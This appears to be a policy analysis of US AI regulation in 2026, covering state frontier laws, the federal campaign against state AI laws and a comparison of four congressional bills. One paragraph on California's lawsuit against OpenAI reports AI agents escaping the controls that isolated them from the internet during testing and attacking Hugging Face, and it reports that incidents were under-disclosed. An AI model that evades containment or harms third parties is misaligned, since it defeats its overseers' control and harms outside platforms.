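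California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, explain how they applied it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by these larger developers.

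California requires by statute some of what Biden had required by executive order, and it uses the same computing threshold. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Neither law requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model, so both are much closer to disclosure rules than to licensing requirements.

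State officials can also use older, more general laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, which the FTC is also investigating. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accused the company of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk.

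According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but disclosed only 27 of them to the public. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

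Bonta relies on California's ban on unfair business practices and on its public-nuisance law, which covers harm to rights a community shares. The ban carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation, which would matter little to OpenAI unless a court counted a great many violations. The binding orders he has requested could matter more, because a judge could spend years supervising how OpenAI tests its agents. The case would continue even if the FTC dropped its investigation.

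Politics can also influence state enforcement. Most state attorneys general, including California's, win office in partisan elections, and they can choose targets for publicity. State cases give the public a second enforcer with different political incentives, which is useful when the federal enforcer may be reluctant to act. But one company could face several governments over the same incident while a rival faces none.

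### The federal campaign against state AI laws

With his order of December 11, 2025, Trump tried to limit these laws without waiting for Congress. He argued that 50 different sets of rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders. The second point has some force for frontier models, since a developer is unlikely to build a separate version for each state. S&P Global reports that two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, asked the government to target the RAISE Act because it would make New York a "de facto national regulator". New Yorkers would be setting rules for a product that people in every other state use, although Congress could fix that by passing a national standard.

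The order's text, published in the Federal Register, gives several agencies a part in the campaign:

- The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to deny some broadband money to states on the list.
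- Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that would not promise to suspend such laws.
- The FCC was to start work on its disclosure standard once the list appeared, and the FTC was to write its policy statement on state AI laws.

Under the order, White House advisers must also draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the task force may still challenge a state law on one of those subjects.

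The President can speed up lawsuits against state AI laws, but he cannot create the legal grounds for them. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. That decision makes it harder to strike down a state AI law just because it affects companies in other states. It is also hard to argue that federal law already overrides state AI laws, because Congress has enacted so little on AI.

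The order gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to issue the Commerce list, the broadband conditions and the FTC statement, but none had appeared by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The broadband threat puts $21 billion at stake for states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Officials said they needed longer to review comments. The threat can put pressure on states even if nobody carries it out, because they have to plan their budgets without knowing whether the money will come.

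#### Colorado

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, and its first major target was Colorado's AI Act. The act required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9. On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was asking to join the case on xAI's side.

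The department argued that Colorado's act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said the act required companies to guard against unintended differences in outcome between groups but exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This argument would be of little use against California's or New York's frontier laws, which do not mention race or sex in their rules on catastrophic risk.

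No court decided whether the argument was right. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and a judge agreed on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that companies would not be penalized for anything they did up to two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the act. On May 14, Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

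The administration could fairly count this as a success, but it may not have caused the repeal. Colorado had already postponed the original act once. The law firm Proskauer notes that on March 17, three weeks before xAI sued, a state working group had proposed a much narrower law based on transparency and notice. The lawsuit probably added urgency, since the replacement bill passed the state Senate six days after lawmakers introduced it.

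Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement of the new act was still suspended in the autumn while the attorney general prepared detailed rules. Under the April agreement, xAI can wait until 28 days after the final rules to ask the court to block the law, so the dispute could easily continue past January.

In the policy statement it proposed in July, the FTC still used Colorado as its example and argued that federal law implicitly overrides such a state law where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed the provision in question, as States Newsroom's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told the outlet that the statement's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". Since Loper Bright, judges also don't have to accept the FTC's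 interpretation of its own statute.

#### Minnesota

The administration has had less success in Minnesota. The state banned "nudification" tools, which use AI to create realistic nude images of real people, with a $500,000 penalty per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department supported xAI, according to *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026).

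Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban on September 4. He noted that the state had passed it "democratically and nearly unanimously" to prevent a harm that nobody disputed. But he relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and on the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech argument. The company appealed the same day.

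#### Have states backed down?

States have kept legislating under this pressure. They enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before, according to a count that S&P Global cites. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing such laws despite Trump's warning. Since October 1, Connecticut has required employers that give formal notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved, Mills reports. Tyler Thompson, a Denver lawyer at Reed Smith, expects states to focus on narrower subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes and children's safety. If he is right, the campaign may still reduce the number of broad AI laws without winning many cases.

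California has the most to lose, since it has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Its frontier law has a better chance in court than Colorado's original act had, because it mostly requires developers to disclose what they do and doesn't dictate what their models should answer. But the December order singles out laws that compel companies to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, and the courts have not settled how far a state can go in requiring developers to describe their models' dangers.

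Congress is a greater threat to state frontier laws than the task force. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Developers would have one national rule, in a statute that no President could revoke alone. But if federal officials chose not to enforce it, California and New York could no longer enforce their own frontier laws instead.

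## How could AI oversight be made to last when the President can fire its head?

Since Trump v. Slaughter, Congress cannot stop the President from firing the head of an AI regulator that has enforcement powers. It can still limit how much depends on that person by passing a statute that puts duties directly on AI companies, sends copies of their safety reports to people the President does not control, and lets states sue violators. A hostile or indifferent administration could partly get around each of these measures, and the bills before Congress in December 2026 leave it some easy ways to do so.

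Four proposals matter most. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a rewritten version, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan revised in November without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The other two proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

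### Deadlines, and duties that need no official

If Congress puts a deadline in a statute, outsiders can sue to enforce it. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In 2011 Congress ordered the Food and Drug Administration to write food safety rules by set dates. The agency fell behind, an advocacy group sued, and in 2013 a federal judge ruled that the delay was unlawful. The agency then agreed to a schedule and finished the main rules by 2016.

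A court can order an agency to act but normally cannot tell it what to decide, so an administration that dislikes a required safety rule can meet a deadline by issuing a weak version. Anyone who sues must also show a concrete injury, and a general worry about AI would not be enough.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to issue regulations on companies' safety plans, the licensing of private verifiers, and which changes to a model count as substantial. The schedule is tight, since the Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose a reporting rule under Biden's order. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. If the Under Secretary missed the deadline, a court would probably allow more time. Firms that wanted to become verifiers would at least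 have a clear interest in suing, because they could not start work until the licensing rules existed.

A duty on companies is more robust than a deadline for an official, because it can take effect even if nobody in government does anything. One year after the bill became law, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it, even if the administration had left the Under Secretary's post empty. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it spent at least $1 billion on AI and took in more than $50 million.

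The bill's most demanding duty is much easier to stall. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. This duty begins up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for the work, so it never begins if the Under Secretary never licenses one. The 180-day deadline applies only to the licensing regulations. A rejected applicant could sue, but the duty would probably have to wait for the result. Congress could close this gap by setting a calendar date for the duty to begin and having the Center do the assessments if no licensed verifier exists.

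The Under Secretary could also reduce the number of companies the law covers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary may raise the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations that defines a frontier model but may not lower it. Under the bill, the thresholds should capture the models that pose catastrophic risks, so a court could strike down an increase that ignored the evidence. Still, one administration could narrow the law by regulation, and a later one would need a new act of Congress to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing.

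### Publishing results and reporting to Congress

The government already publishes some safety results in a way that is hard to stop. It crash-tests new cars, and carmakers must print the star ratings on the window sticker. Under a comparable law for AI, customers would see test results without an official having to approve their release.

The FRONTIER Act requires developers to post a summary and a redacted copy of each report from an auditor or verifier on their websites within 30 days of receiving it. They must also send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and any state attorney general who has signed up. In June 2026, officials told the Center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. If the Act had been in force, the White House could not have recalled reports that state officials already held. Developers must also keep full copies of the annual audits for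 five years after withdrawing a model, so a new administration could read any audits its predecessor had ignored.

Developers could use redactions to get around these rules. They may black out trade secrets, details of their safeguards and anything that bears on public safety or national security, as long as they explain why. If a state attorney general complains that a company has hidden too much of a verifier's report, the Under Secretary decides. An Under Secretary friendly to developers could approve nearly every redaction, so a judge would be a safer choice. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists could not use that law to obtain them.

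A duty on companies to publish does not cover tests that the government runs. The SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators, so it would need to separately require officials to release their findings, with a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker.

Reports to Congress are a weaker tool, because an agency can send them late or say very little, usually without penalty. From 2028 the Under Secretary would report each year on serious incidents, but only in anonymous and aggregate form, so Congress could not tell from the reports whether two companies with similar incidents got similar treatment. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, another bill would make the Energy Department recommend a permanent system of AI oversight to Congress within 360 days, based on a testing programme, but an unwilling Energy Secretary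 could meet that deadline by recommending almost nothing.

An auditor who works for Congress is harder to silence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programmes, and the President cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. The Slaughter ruling left room for such investigative work. The FRONTIER Act calls only for a yearly GAO report on the market for verifiers and their independence from the AI industry. Congress could also have the GAO use the confidential reports to compare how the regulator treated different developers. Agencies sometimes resist the GAO's requests for documents, and it cannot order them to change anything. But it could tell Congress about favouritism that nobody else could see.

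### Staff, money and inspectors general

Required tests accomplish little without people to run or check them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), comments by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology on one blueprint for AI law, warns that a testing requirement binds only "in proportion to" the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Congress could guarantee technical staff ordinary civil-service protection and keep their posts out of Schedule Policy/Career. Courts still let Congress protect lower-ranking officials, though they may narrow that rule after Slaughter. The testers could instead work in a body like the national laboratories, where most staff are employed by a university or contractor rather than the federal government. Neither arrangement would stop an administration from leaving posts unfilled, giving the staff other work or letting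 the contract lapse.

The Great American AI Act provided more support for staffing than its successor, the July FRONTIER Act. According to the LessWrong essay, it authorised $100 million a year for the Center for three years and let it pay experts more than the normal federal scale. The FRONTIER Act created the Under Secretary's post in one line of its definitions, with no authorised budget or special hiring powers, and did not mention the Center. The Commerce Secretary would fill the post without the Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries need. Senators could use a confirmation hearing to obtain public promises about testing and enforcement, though confirmation would not prevent a later dismissal.

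Fees can free a regulator from yearly budget fights. The main supervisor of national banks is funded by fees the banks pay, and in 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. Independent funding can protect an agency from a hostile Congress, but the agency's head can still decline the money. The FRONTIER Act's fees would raise little in any case, since they may cover only the cost of registering large developers.

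An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency and reports to both its head and Congress. The Commerce Department has one, who could look into claims that officials had altered or withheld a test result. By law, the President must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing an inspector general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 without doing so. That September, a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. Inspectors general can still expose interference, but they now know they could lose their jobs even if the dismissal is unlawful.

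### Suits by states and injured people

Some federal laws let others enforce them when the government does not. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets citizens sue a polluter unless the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who signs up could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The state could also ask a court to order the developer to comply.

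But the federal Attorney General could block the state by suing the developer. While the federal case continued, no state could sue the same developer over the same violations, and any state case already under way would have to pause. A paused case could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. Unlike the Clean Air Act, the bill does not require the federal government to pursue its case diligently. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case, let it drag on and settle on easy terms. Copying the Clean Air Act's wording would give states a way to object.

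Lawsuits by injured people depend less on the administration. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm gives a developer's other duties consequences. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

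Outsiders also cannot sue over dangers they do not know about, so enforcement depends partly on employees who report them. The draft Great American AI Act includes whistleblower protections. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

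### How the four bills compare

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Center, with private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary in emergencies; an under secretary on rules and licences; private verifiers on safeguards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, with private verifiers | The Center and the Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators |
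| What is mandatory | Disclosure, and private verification for the most powerful models | Safety plans, audits and incident reports; private verification for the largest developers | Government approval before release | Government testing before internal or public use; government safety standards |
| Who can sue | Federal and state attorneys general | The same, but a federal case blocks state cases | Hashim and colleagues mention no special right to sue | Third parties harmed by a model's unintended actions |
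| What the President controls | The Commerce Secretary, who appoints the Center's director | The Commerce Secretary, who appoints the under secretary; the Attorney General | The Commerce Department, and so the approvals | The Commerce Department, and so the evaluators and any order to block a model |
| What happens to state law | A three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models | Blocks new state laws on the same safety subjects; the November revision leaves stronger ones alone | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand |

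All four bills leave the main decisions to the Commerce Department, an executive agency. After *Slaughter*, a new commission would be only slightly better protected from the President, so the important difference between the bills is what happens if the department does nothing.

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Neglecting the office that grants approval would delay releases, so developers would press the administration to staff it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that a mandatory system could build on the benchmark created under the June order.

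Licensing is therefore hard to end through neglect, but it also gives the President the most power over individual companies. An official could approve one developer's model in a week and keep a rival waiting for months. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Published criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal would make that approach fairer.

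Under the FRONTIER Act, neglect would have the opposite effect, because a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Secretary ordered it to stop. The Secretary could do so if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and could restrict even a model the developer used only internally. The order would have to state its factual basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer would have to obey as soon as it received it. Such an order would be a clear improvement on the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

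Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. The Secretary must attach a technical assessment only if the department has published relevant methods, so a Secretary who publishes none can skip it. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary but may ignore the advice. Nothing requires the Secretary to act, even when a verifier finds an imminent danger. The verifier must refer the danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary only has to consider issuing an order.

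As a second route, the June draft would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier considered too dangerous to release, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the draft. A judge would then decide, on evidence both sides could contest. If Congress restored that provision, states could act when the Commerce Secretary would not.

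The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the four. Its evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Center could limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities or require "meaningful human oversight" of its research. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in early 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028, shortly before a new President takes office. By then, few companies would have adjusted to the system, and its supporters would have hardly any record to cite in its defense.

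Successive bills have quickly left more room for state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the act could displace three states' laws on frontier developers. The July bill overrode only state rules on the catastrophic risks it covers itself, which won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The November revision went further and set a federal minimum that states may exceed, which makes oversight more durable because a state could keep enforcing its own law if federal officials lost interest.

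### Could private bodies do the job?

The President cannot fire a private company's employees, so private verifiers seem to offer some of the independence that commissions have lost. They can also pay enough to compete with AI developers for staff. The Washington Examiner article also argues that the government should license private verifiers, instead of just giving the Center more money, because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet.

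However, a private verification market may have too few customers to be healthy. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent at that scale. A verifier with only one or two clients could hardly afford to lose one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities later collapsed.

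The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by barring developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result and by requiring the Under Secretary to find that a verifier is independent of the AI industry before licensing it. But developers still choose their verifiers, so a lenient one may attract more business. Having the regulator assign verifiers would remove the incentive to be lenient, but it would also let a partisan regulator send the harshest one to a company it disliked.

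The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing proof of wilful misconduct. Supporters can argue that no firm would accept this work if one missed danger could bankrupt it. But with lawsuits so limited, a verifier's main reason to be careful would be to keep its licence, which the Under Secretary controls. An administration could let careless verifiers keep their licences or find reasons to revoke a strict one's. The bill would still provide more supervision than the September accord, whose auditors the government does not license.

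Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different private route in July 2026, a standards body for the AI industry modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to join, and their fees pay for its inspectors. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its punishments. An AI version could keep its staff, income and testing methods when a new president took office, and its existing rules would stay in force if the supervising agency lost interest.

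The main legal obstacle is that Congress may not give government power to a private body that no agency controls. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing under the FTC's supervision. A federal appeals court struck this down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules, and within weeks Congress gave the FTC that power. In 2024 another appeals court held on similar grounds that FINRA, a private body that regulates brokerage firms, probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision.

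An AI standards body would therefore need a federal agency above it with real power to overrule it, and the President could dismiss that agency's leaders. The FINRA model protects oversight much better against an administration that neglects it than against one that wants weaker rules, which could order the agency to impose them.

Industry capture is a bigger danger in AI than in finance. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and no single firm dominates it. Google, OpenAI and a few others would provide most of the money and expertise for a self-regulatory body in AI, and they could choose standards that suited their own methods or were too expensive for newcomers. Public board members and open records would help. But a body that depends on a handful of companies is poorly suited to decide alone whether one of them may release a dangerous model. It would be better at writing tests for a government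 agency to enforce.

### Would lasting rules lock in mistakes?

Any law that prevents Presidents from scrapping AI safety rules also prevents them from fixing flawed ones. This is a serious problem in AI, where a sensible test can become useless within a year. A statute that permanently fixed a computing threshold, for example, could miss dangerous models while burdening harmless ones. Companies may also learn to pass a required test without becoming safer.

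People who want stricter rules have a similar worry. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation later. Once Congress has passed a law, it may not return to the subject for years.

Defenders of the FRONTIER Act reply that it avoids the problem of outdated tests by leaving technical details out of the statute. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, praises it for licensing organisations to judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, so that methods can change with the technology. The Under Secretary would also have to review the rules on safety plans every year. This is a good answer, but it makes the law somewhat less durable because it leaves important choices to an official whom the White House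 can influence.

Congress can reduce that drawback by making some rules permanent and leaving others open to revision. It could permanently require developers to test their models, publish the results and send copies to the states, while letting experts revise the tests and thresholds if they give written reasons. Disclosure rules are suited to permanence because a mistake in one mostly wastes time on paperwork. Bans and grants of immunity should be easier to change, since a mistaken ban could keep a useful model off the market and mistaken immunity could leave victims without compensation.

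Expiry dates are another common answer, and the Great American AI Act's ban on state laws had one. They work better for provisions that take power away from someone else than for safety duties, because a President who opposed a duty could end it just by vetoing the renewal.

Leaving frontier models without binding federal rules is also a policy that is hard to reverse, because passing a law takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the President's signature. The worry about lock-in is therefore a strong reason to keep technical standards out of a statute, but a weak reason to have no statute at all.

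### A new Congress and the same President

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires with the current Congress, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. AI bills have moved slowly so far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the last weeks of the old Congress to pass their own bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that one Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and give developers a legal duty of care, but would also override state AI laws.

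Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Some Republicans are interested in AI safety. Representative Celeste Maloy is backing the SAFE AI Act, and Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that handles most technology bills, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. But it is much easier for a Republican to support one emergency power than to vote to override a President of their own party.

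The veto also affects what goes into a bill. A President has less reason to object to new powers for the Commerce Department, which he controls, than to provisions that let states sue, limit the reassignment of staff or impose publication requirements he cannot suspend. Those provisions are the most likely to make oversight last, but sponsors who need his signature will be tempted to give them up first. To keep them, sponsors could try attaching the bill to a budget or defence bill that he wants to sign.

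States can pass AI laws without the President's signature. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that states offer the best chance of fast action. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on the report's recommendations with the legislature in January.
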